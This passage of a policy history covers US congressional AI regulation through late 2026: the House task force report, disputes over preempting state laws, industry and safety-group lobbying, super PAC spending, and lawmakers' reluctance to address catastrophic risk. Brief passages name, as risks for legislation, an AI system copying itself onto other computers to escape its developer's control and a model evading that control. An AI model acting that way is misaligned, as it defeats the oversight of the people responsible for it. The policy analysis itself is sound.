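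The first five chapters cover the government's use of AI, federal preemption of state law, privacy, national security, and research and standards. The next five cover civil rights, education and work, intellectual property, the authenticity of online content, and open and closed AI systems. The last five cover energy and data centers, small business, agriculture, health care, and financial services.

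The members set out seven principles for Congress:

- Work out whether an AI problem is really new.
- Promote innovation.
- Protect people against risks and harms.
- Have the government lead by using AI responsibly.
- Regulate through the agencies that already oversee each sector.
- Proceed in small steps.
- Keep people at the center of policy.

The first principle is the most useful because it gives Congress a way to sort problems. A problem may be new because AI can do something that was impossible before, or it may be an old one that AI has either changed considerably or left much as it was. Lending discrimination can be of the last kind. If a bank's software turns down women who would have got a loan as men, the bank has broken a credit discrimination law from the 1970s, and Congress may only need to make sure that regulators can examine the software. Voice cloning, by contrast, has changed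 an old problem, since fraud has always been illegal but a criminal can now cheaply imitate a victim's daughter.

A system that copies itself onto other computers to escape its developer's control would belong in the first group. No existing law was written for it, and no sector regulator is responsible for it. By the task force's method, such a system should have been one of the strongest candidates for a new law.

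### What the members wrote about catastrophe

None of the 15 chapters is about catastrophic risk, AGI or loss of control. Loss of control is also not among the six subjects that, according to Insurance Journal, the members said they had not fully explored: international cooperation, supply chains, antitrust, critical infrastructure, the environment and law enforcement.

The report discusses biological weapons in its chapter on open and closed systems. The members found little evidence so far to justify restricting open models, which they valued for encouraging competition and innovation. They advised Congress to focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats, to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of what AI could do, and to keep monitoring the risks of open models. They did not propose requiring developers to test models for abilities that could add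 to these threats before releasing them.

Whether this standard was reasonable depends on what counts as demonstrating a harm. If Congress must wait until somebody has used a model to start a pandemic, the standard rules out prevention. The standard is sensible if a careful experiment showing that a model helps people design a pathogen is enough. Evaluations of biological threats are then the way to meet it, but for an open model, somebody has to run the experiment before the developer publishes the model.

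The national security chapter is mostly about AI as a military tool, including its adoption by America's adversaries and the oversight of autonomous weapons. These subjects are serious, but a country can be well ahead of its rivals in military AI and still be unprepared for an accident in one of its own laboratories.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, was pleased that the members were optimistic and had rejected what Chilson called alarmist "AI doom" scenarios. That overstates what they did, because they had declined to base policy on such scenarios but had not shown them to be wrong.

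### Regulation by sector and in small steps

Under the sectoral approach, the Food and Drug Administration would continue to judge medical devices that use AI, and financial regulators would deal with AI in lending and trading. Congress would fill any gaps it found in their powers. IBM had recommended something similar at the first Senate hearing in 2023. One advantage of the approach is expertise, since an official who has worked on medical devices for twenty years knows which errors are dangerous in a hospital. Another is that Congress does not need a general definition of AI, which is hard to write without including ordinary spreadsheets.

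Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation praised the task force for being precise about what to regulate and who should do it. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also welcomed the report, saying that its findings "closely align with the Chamber's call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach" (*U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI*, 2024).

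Small steps also suited the way Congress works. A narrow bill goes through fewer committees and draws less opposition than a broad one, and lawmakers can correct it later if they are wrong. AI was changing so quickly that a detailed law passed in 2024 might soon have been out of date.

Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a group that works on children and technology, made the main objection. Fazlullah argued that sector regulators act "ex post," after the harm occurs, and that the task force had not asked for basic guardrails or safety requirements early in a product's development. Fazlullah wrote that Congress had waited in the same way with social media. Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital rights group, was more positive about the report overall but also wanted companies to assess the effects of their systems before releasing them.

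Some sector regulators act before a product goes on sale. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews many medical devices first, so Fazlullah's objection is weaker for hospitals than for chatbots. It is strongest for general-purpose models, which belong to no sector. A company that sells the same model to banks, schools and laboratories might deal with a dozen regulators, and none of them would be responsible for checking whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

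Relying on existing agencies also became harder in June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. A regulator that applied a 1970s law to a new kind of AI system therefore ran a greater risk of losing in court. The agencies also lacked money and legal powers, as Coons had pointed out in 2023. The sectoral approach can work, but only if Congress gives them the money and powers they lack.

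The argument for small steps depends on Congress being able to recover from a mistake. It usually can with hiring software or crop forecasts, where the damage is limited and visible, but it could not if a released model helped cause a pandemic. A consistent incrementalist could still have asked for a small first step toward preventing that, such as requiring companies to give the government the results of their own tests for biological risks.

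### Reactions to the report

Iyer and Hendrix collected fifteen reactions to the report, and most were friendlier than those to the Senate roadmap. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union had criticized the roadmap for its vagueness about discrimination. He called the House report, which gave civil rights a whole chapter, "an important recognition" that AI was already harming people through discrimination and surveillance. He still wanted more concrete action to protect people.

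Other civil rights groups reacted similarly. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights thanked Lieu and Jeffries for making sure that the task force considered civil rights, and noted that she and several colleagues had spoken to it. But she found "notable gaps," including no required testing and no ban on biased AI. Damon Hewitt and Alex Ault of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act, which their group had endorsed. Ault warned against signing "blank checks" for AI development while Black people and other communities of color suffered the consequences.

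Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute was more critical, and thought the members had described many harms but offered few meaningful remedies, and were "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption and acceleration." She saw the same tendency in that week's defense bill. Courtney Radsch, who had warned that the roadmap's funding might subsidize the wealthiest companies, complained that the House members had left antitrust to an appendix of topics to consider later.

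Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought the parties had shown some promise of agreeing on AI's worst risks a year earlier. She believed Congress had since "mostly failed to act," but saw the recommendations as a good basis for the next Congress. The CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), written for an association of computing researchers, was also favorable and approved of the emphasis on research. It quoted the task force members' description of their work as "a tool for identifying and evaluating AI policy proposals."

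The reaction from the Center for AI Policy is harder to explain. In May its director, Green-Lowe, had complained that the Senate roadmap had no destination. Now he called the House report "a critical step forward," although it had no chapter on the subject his group cared most about. He may have wanted to stay on good terms with Obernolte, who would be in the majority in the next Congress. He carefully picked the quotations that best support a new law on frontier models, the members' statements that some AI risks are "truly new" and that recent problems need a closer look at whether existing regulation can handle them.

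None of the fifteen statements that Iyer and Hendrix published complained that the task force had neglected catastrophic risk. One of them, by Laura MacCleery of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, argued that the real "x-risk" (slang for existential risk) was weak data privacy. The members therefore faced almost no backlash for leaving catastrophic risk out.

### The chapter on preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but Congress decides how much room to leave the states. Congress can set a floor, as it does with the minimum wage, which states may raise but not lower. It can also set a ceiling, as it does with nutrition labels on food, where states generally can't require a different label. A single law can set a floor for one subject and a ceiling for another.

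The task force explained these options and found that preemption had benefits and drawbacks. A company that sells software in every state would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. But states can act sooner than Congress, and other states can learn from their mistakes. The members also warned that Congress would need to define its terms carefully, since the definition of AI in a preemption law determines which state laws it overrides. They did not choose between a floor and a ceiling. The chapter's only recommendation was that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that already applied to AI in each sector.

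Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the rest of the report but wrote that the task force "completely punts on that vitally important issue." He worried most about a law Colorado had passed in May 2024 to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Other states were considering copying it, and Thierer and Chilson feared that such laws could make the task force's other recommendations irrelevant. Venzke instead wanted federal minimum standards that states could add to.

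The argument about a patchwork of state laws is stronger for laws on developing AI models than for laws on using them. A developer usually builds one model and sells it everywhere, so fifty different rules on how to train or test it would be a real burden. Rules on how employers in Denver use hiring software mostly affect Colorado employers, who already follow the state's other employment laws. This seems to favor preempting state laws on development and leaving use to the states. But laws on development are the most likely to deal with catastrophic risk, so if Congress preempted them without replacing them, nobody would be regulating that risk.

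### The ten-year ban that the Senate removed

On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision barred states from enforcing nearly any law that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. Obernolte supported the ban. Lieu and every other House Democrat voted against the bill. Congress had not commissioned the study their task force recommended.

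The ban also went against the task force's warning about definitions. Its definition of an automated decision system included processes derived from ordinary statistics or data analysis if they produced a score or recommendation that strongly influenced a human decision. The ban exempted general laws that treated AI like any other technology, but it could have blocked state rules on credit scores and insurance formulas that were older than ChatGPT. It would not have replaced the blocked state laws with federal rules.

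Republicans had put the ban in this bill because the Senate could pass it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that prevents opponents from filibustering tax and spending bills. Provisions in such a bill have to affect the budget more than incidentally, which a ban on state AI laws hardly does. Cruz, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, so states that enforced their AI laws would risk losing some of that money.

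Blackburn was the most important Republican opponent. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Critics argued that the exemptions were too weak, and she withdrew her support the day after the agreement. She then offered an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

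The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption. After the deal with Blackburn collapsed, the ban was going to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The vote does show that supporters could not get even a simple majority for preemption with nothing in return. It was also a rare case of Congress overwhelmingly resisting the AI industry's preferences, though it did so by leaving state laws in place rather than passing its own.

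### Where preemption stood in late 2026

In September 2025 California enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that December. If the ten-year ban had become law, neither state could have enforced these rules before 2035.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, hoping to attach it to the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order again used broadband money to pressure the states.

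An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or with something Congress has passed. EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that December and holds that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group is right about presidents. An agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only where Congress has given it the power to make that regulation, and Congress had never given any agency broad power over AI. Colorado became the test case, and the dispute over its law had reached the courts by October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

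In Congress, Obernolte looked for a compromise. On June 4, 2026, he and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The 269-page draft would have required audits twice a year at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also have put existing federal AI programs into law. It would have kept a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks in force through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

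This was a much more serious offer than the 2025 ban, because states would have lost their laws on development only temporarily and companies would have accepted federal audits. House Democrats rejected it within hours, even though Trahan is a Democrat, and labor unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group thought it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The next month Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose original version would have overridden fewer state laws.

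| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal duties for developers in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits twice a year | House Democrats rejected it |
| FRONTIER Act, original version, July 2026 | New duties on frontier developers in several areas | Safety reports, audits and outside verifiers | Trahan's revised version dropped the override |

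Each version required the states to give up less than the one before, and those from 2026 onward included federal rules in exchange. The trade can be good for people worried about catastrophe, since a federal regulator could require classified tests that no state is equipped to run. But the federal rules have to be at least as strong as the state laws they replace and take effect by the time those laws lapse.

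## Lobbying by AI companies, investors and safety groups

About 650 organizations reported lobbying the federal government on AI in 2024, roughly four times as many as in 2022. Judging by the public evidence, companies probably influenced what Congress considered reasonable, but nobody has shown that they blocked a particular bill on catastrophic risk. Some lawmakers and lobbyists go further than this evidence and say that lobbying is why Congress passed so little.

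Lobbyists meet members of Congress and their staff, explain what a client wants and often suggest wording for a bill. Groups can also comment on drafts, as Romney and his colleagues invited people to do in 2024. Foundations can pay for experts to work on a congressional staff for a year or two. Companies and wealthy people can spend on elections, which helps candidates who agree with them and may frighten those who don't.

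### What lobbying reports can and can't show

An organization that discusses specific laws or regulations with federal officials or their staff must report it every quarter. *AI Lobby Expands* explains that OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, searched these reports for "AI" and "artificial intelligence." Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024) reports that the search found 158 organizations for 2022. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives 458 for 2023 and 648 for 2024, a rise of 41 percent. Other articles put the 2023 figure at 451 or 460, probably because some organizations file late or correct their reports.

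The consumer group Public Citizen counted more organizations in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* because it used a wider definition that included self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. Its *Generative Influence* counted individual lobbyists instead, and found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked at least partly on AI in 2025.

| Year | Organizations (OpenSecrets) | Organizations (Public Citizen, wider definition) | Individual lobbyists (Public Citizen, *Generative Influence*) |
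|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 272 | 1,332 |
| 2023 | 458 | 566 | 2,210 |
| 2024 | 648 | No figure | 3,101 |
| 2025 | No figure | No figure | 3,570 |

All three counts rose steeply, but part of the rise comes from technology lobbyists relabeling themselves as AI lobbyists. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, said that anyone who had lobbied on technology had "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist" (Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*). The counts also don't separate a hospital chain that wants Medicare to pay for AI scans from a company that opposes a licensing requirement.

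Lobbying disclosure reports name the bills a lobbyist worked on, but they don't have to state which side the client took or which members the lobbyist met. They also give one total for all the lobbyist's work for that client. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) reports that Meta spent $24.2 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $19.3 million in 2023. Some of that money went to lobbying on children's safety, privacy and other subjects. Henshall notes that nobody knows how much companies spent on AI alone. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) has the best available estimate, which is that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

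Much persuasion never appears in lobbying reports. An executive who lobbies only occasionally doesn't have to register. The evening before his May 2023 testimony, Altman had dinner with about 60 House members at an event hosted by Lieu and Mike Johnson, who became Speaker that October.

### What the companies asked for after 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's Altman and Microsoft's Smith endorsed licensing, and Anthropic's Amodei asked for mandatory testing before release. Congress had no licensing bill for them to support until December 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft did back the bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, and Microsoft also backed the CREATE AI Act. Neither bill would have stopped a company from releasing an AI system, so the companies gave up little by supporting them.

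There were early signs that OpenAI privately wanted less regulation than it called for in public. In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act.

In 2024, a California bill called SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply. The bill was less strict than what Altman had proposed to the Senate because it didn't require a license. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that Congress should set the rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After the sponsor made several of them, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

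OpenAI's argument for federal rules was reasonable, since a developer sells the same model in every state. It would have been more convincing if the company had still been pressing Congress to require licenses. In March 2025, OpenAI instead asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws and let companies work with federal testers voluntarily.

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union and create a "heavy-handed" process of prior government approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous." The question was loaded, and the European law doesn't require government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Altman could have opposed a heavy-handed process while still defending approval for the most dangerous systems, as he had about two years earlier, but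 he didn't.

He may have changed his mind for good reasons. Chinese developers had caught up faster than most people expected, and Congress was clearly not going to pass a licensing requirement. But models had also become far more capable, and in 2023 he had said licensing was meant for more capable models.

Anthropic changed its position less, at least until 2026. It opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and endorsed the California law that requires safety plans. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress.

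Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), which summarizes Politico's report, adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours. The AI company could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

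Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Under the draft, officials would have to prove the danger to a court before they could block the model, and a delay of a few weeks can matter a great deal when the danger is imminent. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the model before the danger is proved in court.

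*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the company's draft. It would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording wasn't precise enough. The company could fairly reply that it had published the same general proposals in June, so the draft was not a secret reversal. The draft would have created federal powers over frontier models, including models that escape control, a risk that Romney's bill had left out. But in 2023 Amodei had wanted companies to pass tests before releasing a model, whereas the draft would have let them release it unless the government proved that catastrophe was close.

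### The campaign for open models

Other companies had opposed licensing from the start. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and a license requiring control over who used a model would have threatened that business. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in startups that built on such models. In December 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that promotes open AI.

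They mainly argued that licensing would entrench large firms. A license costs roughly the same to obtain regardless of a company's size, so it burdens small companies more. A license that required control over a model after its release would shut out open developers altogether. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would have this effect.

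The charge that licensing would protect established AI companies from competitors fits the broad Blumenthal–Hawley framework better than Romney's bill, which had a high threshold. OpenAI's behavior also counts against the charge. If the company had expected this protection, it would have had every reason to keep asking for a license, but by 2025 it was calling government approval a disaster.

The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can use the charge of "regulatory capture" to avoid rules altogether. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had as much money at stake in preventing a licensing requirement as OpenAI might have had in getting one. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but it deserves the same suspicion as Altman's.

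In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, announced that the firm would give money to candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) said many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

The campaign had its clearest federal success at the Commerce Department rather than in Congress. Biden's executive order had told the department to study open models, and it received more than 300 public comments. In July 2024 it advised against restricting the models for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks. The comments may have helped, but officials also said they had too little evidence of danger to justify a restriction, which was a defensible judgment at the time. The House task force took much the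 same position that December.

### Safety groups and the congressional fellows

Groups worried about catastrophe from AI, such as the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute, also lobbied, but with far fewer lobbyists than the companies. Wei and colleagues cite a Public Citizen finding that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. The Future of Life Institute was well funded, having received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, but it spent very little on registered lobbying compared with Meta.

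The biggest controversy concerned privately funded fellows working in Congress. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. One fellow had come to Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI.

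The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trained the fellows and helped them find one- or two-year placements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reports that most specialized in AI or biotechnology, and that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

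Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff in Congress who might write AI laws (Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). Fortune reported that other critics feared the fellows would shift attention from present dangers to distant ones. Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had attended Schumer's first forum, raised the entrenchment objection to the network's support for licensing, according to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, the conservative magazine The New American's account of Politico's findings.

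Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organization and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Horizon said the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs.

The critics were right that a funder can have influence without giving orders. If a foundation pays for experts on AI and pandemics but not for experts on housing discrimination, members of Congress will hear more about AI and pandemics. A dozen fellows can also have more influence than hundreds of lobbyists, because a fellow may draft the bill. The public should therefore be able to find out easily who pays them.

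But Stretton went too far in treating the fellows as the industry's own staff. A foundation with ties to AI companies funded them, not the companies themselves. Outside organizations have also paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, because Congress has few of its own. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to favor the most extreme forms of regulation. The program did not secure a licensing law, if that was its aim.

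### Studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues studied how companies influence American AI policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They counted a policy as regulatory capture only if it both went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence.

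The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss, for example by telling them that regulation would make the US lose the race with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Only four experts considered donations an important channel at the time.

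Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules designed to keep out competitors. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, and one dismissed the idea that this applied to developers who could afford "billion-dollar training runs." This is some evidence against the charge that AI companies use regulation to entrench themselves, though it comes from very few people.

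The study's interviewers recruited participants partly through people they knew, and experts' opinions about which channels matter don't measure what those channels achieved. The interviews also took place before Congress considered its main AI bills of 2024. They are good evidence of how insiders thought influence worked, but not of why a later bill failed.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings held by Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were advancing American values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. For example, Altman said that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet help cure cancer, but Blumenthal later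 listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses."

That observation is useful, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom. Leach quotes both Nvidia's Dally and Senator Booker saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Booker said it in May, four months before Dally testified. Leach also concludes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider limiting the power of AI companies, but Blumenthal proposed a license that the government could refuse. Although he rejected a pause and believed AI was unstoppable, he did not give up on regulation.

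In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 examples. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. The articles covered the EU's AI Act and three international summits, so they show how widely companies used the argument but not how it affected Congress.

### Did lobbying stop a bill?

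Lawmakers and lobbyists told reporters in 2024 that the industry's campaign had worked, citing the lack of progress on AI legislation, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. But most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them. Showing that lobbying stopped a bill would require identifying the bill, the company's request and a decision that changed because of it.

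The main bills of 2024 don't fit the claim. Leading AI companies endorsed both bills on the AI Safety Institute, but Cruz and a few other Republicans stopped the Senate version. Romney's bill came too late to pass, even without opposition.

Much of the industry badly wanted to override state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate rejected the idea almost unanimously. The defeat shows that senators would defy the companies when governors, parents' groups and musicians were on the other side. It doesn't prove that the industry's lobbyists were weak, since lobbyists are usually better at preventing a law than passing one.

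The evidence that lobbying influenced a bill is stronger for California's SB 1047, because Anthropic published its requests and they can be compared with the sponsor's changes to the text. No comparable public record exists for a federal bill on catastrophic risk. The Senate Commerce Committee dropped a provision on tracking AI incidents from the Safety Institute bill, possibly at a company's request, but no public source identifies who, if anyone, asked for this.

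Lobbying could have mattered most before there was a bill. Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their licensing framework into legislation, and by 2024 the companies that had praised licensing were putting their effort elsewhere. A senator deciding whether to spend months on a difficult bill would have noticed. This is the most plausible way the industry affected the result, but also the hardest to prove, because the effect would have been that nobody wrote a bill.

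### Money in the 2026 elections

The campaign money Horowitz had promised grew much larger in August 2025, when the super PAC network Leading the Future launched with about $100 million. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Horowitz and his co-founder Marc Andreessen gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The network wanted light federal rules that would override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

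A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives a combined figure of $250 million for AI and cryptocurrency, about $170 million of which came from cryptocurrency.

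The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks became more cautious after that. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, most of it on safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the group had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

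Spending on safe seats can win a politician's gratitude, and it makes a group's record look better than it is. White gives the example of the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, a model for the AI groups. All 74 of the clear or likely favorites it backed won, but only 10 of its 18 candidates in competitive races did.

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

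That claim overstates what the vote can show, because Democrats did well across the country and many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about AI helped some Democrats, but that it was mainly about data centers. A voter who objects to a data center's noise and electricity use may have no opinion on whether the government should license AI models.

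The threat of industry money is less frightening now that members of Congress have seen candidates win against it. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future still finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

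## Why lawmakers were reluctant to regulate catastrophic risk

Lawmakers who were reluctant to regulate catastrophic risk said that the evidence was thin, that visible harms were more urgent, that China might overtake the United States, or that the White House was already acting. Few said outright that AI could never cause a catastrophe. Many Republicans also came to oppose new AI rules in general.

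Schumer's group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024, so an argument first made that August is a poor explanation for why the group asked so little of AI companies.

| Reason | Before the roadmap | After the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | Young, December 2023, wanted a way to measure risks | Lofgren, August 2024, saw "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm |
| Visible harms first | Lofgren, October 2023, wanted rules on "demonstrable harms" | Eight California Democrats, August 2024 |
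| Foreign competition | Rounds, December 2023, on Europe and "our adversaries" | Two California Democrats, August 2024, on China |
| The White House was acting | No clear example; Schumer and Beyer argued the opposite | Lofgren, September 2024 |
| Party opposition to new rules | Lucas, October 2023, warned against "rushing to regulate" | Republican platform and Cruz, July 2024 |

Competition and the wish to learn more before acting came up early enough to have shaped the roadmap. The formal Republican position and the argument about the White House came up too late. However, politicians can hold a view for months before they voice it, and their public reasons may not be their real ones.

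### Too little evidence

Democrats made the most detailed case that evidence was lacking when they argued against a state bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models. On August 7, 2024, while the bill was moving through the state legislature, Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. In the letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she called the science of AI safety immature and objected that the bill tied developers' liability to tests and guidance that did not yet exist. She also saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

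On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Governor Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) lists the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that researchers disagreed even about its definitions. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools that people need to make weapons.

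This is a serious argument, and Amodei had made a version of it in 2023 when he warned that oversight could become a rubber stamp. A rule on physical tools does not depend on unreliable tests. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check an order for dangerous sequences whatever software the buyer used.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. As for the missing standards, NIST had just published draft guidance, and Wiener thought a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never pass anything.

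Lofgren asked for evidence of harm, but the fair question was whether models had dangerous abilities. The answer was still uncertain in August 2024, since the developers' strongest warnings about biological weapons came only in 2025. She was right that the tests were poor, which is a good reason not to make companies pass them before selling a model, but a much weaker reason not to make companies run them and report the results.

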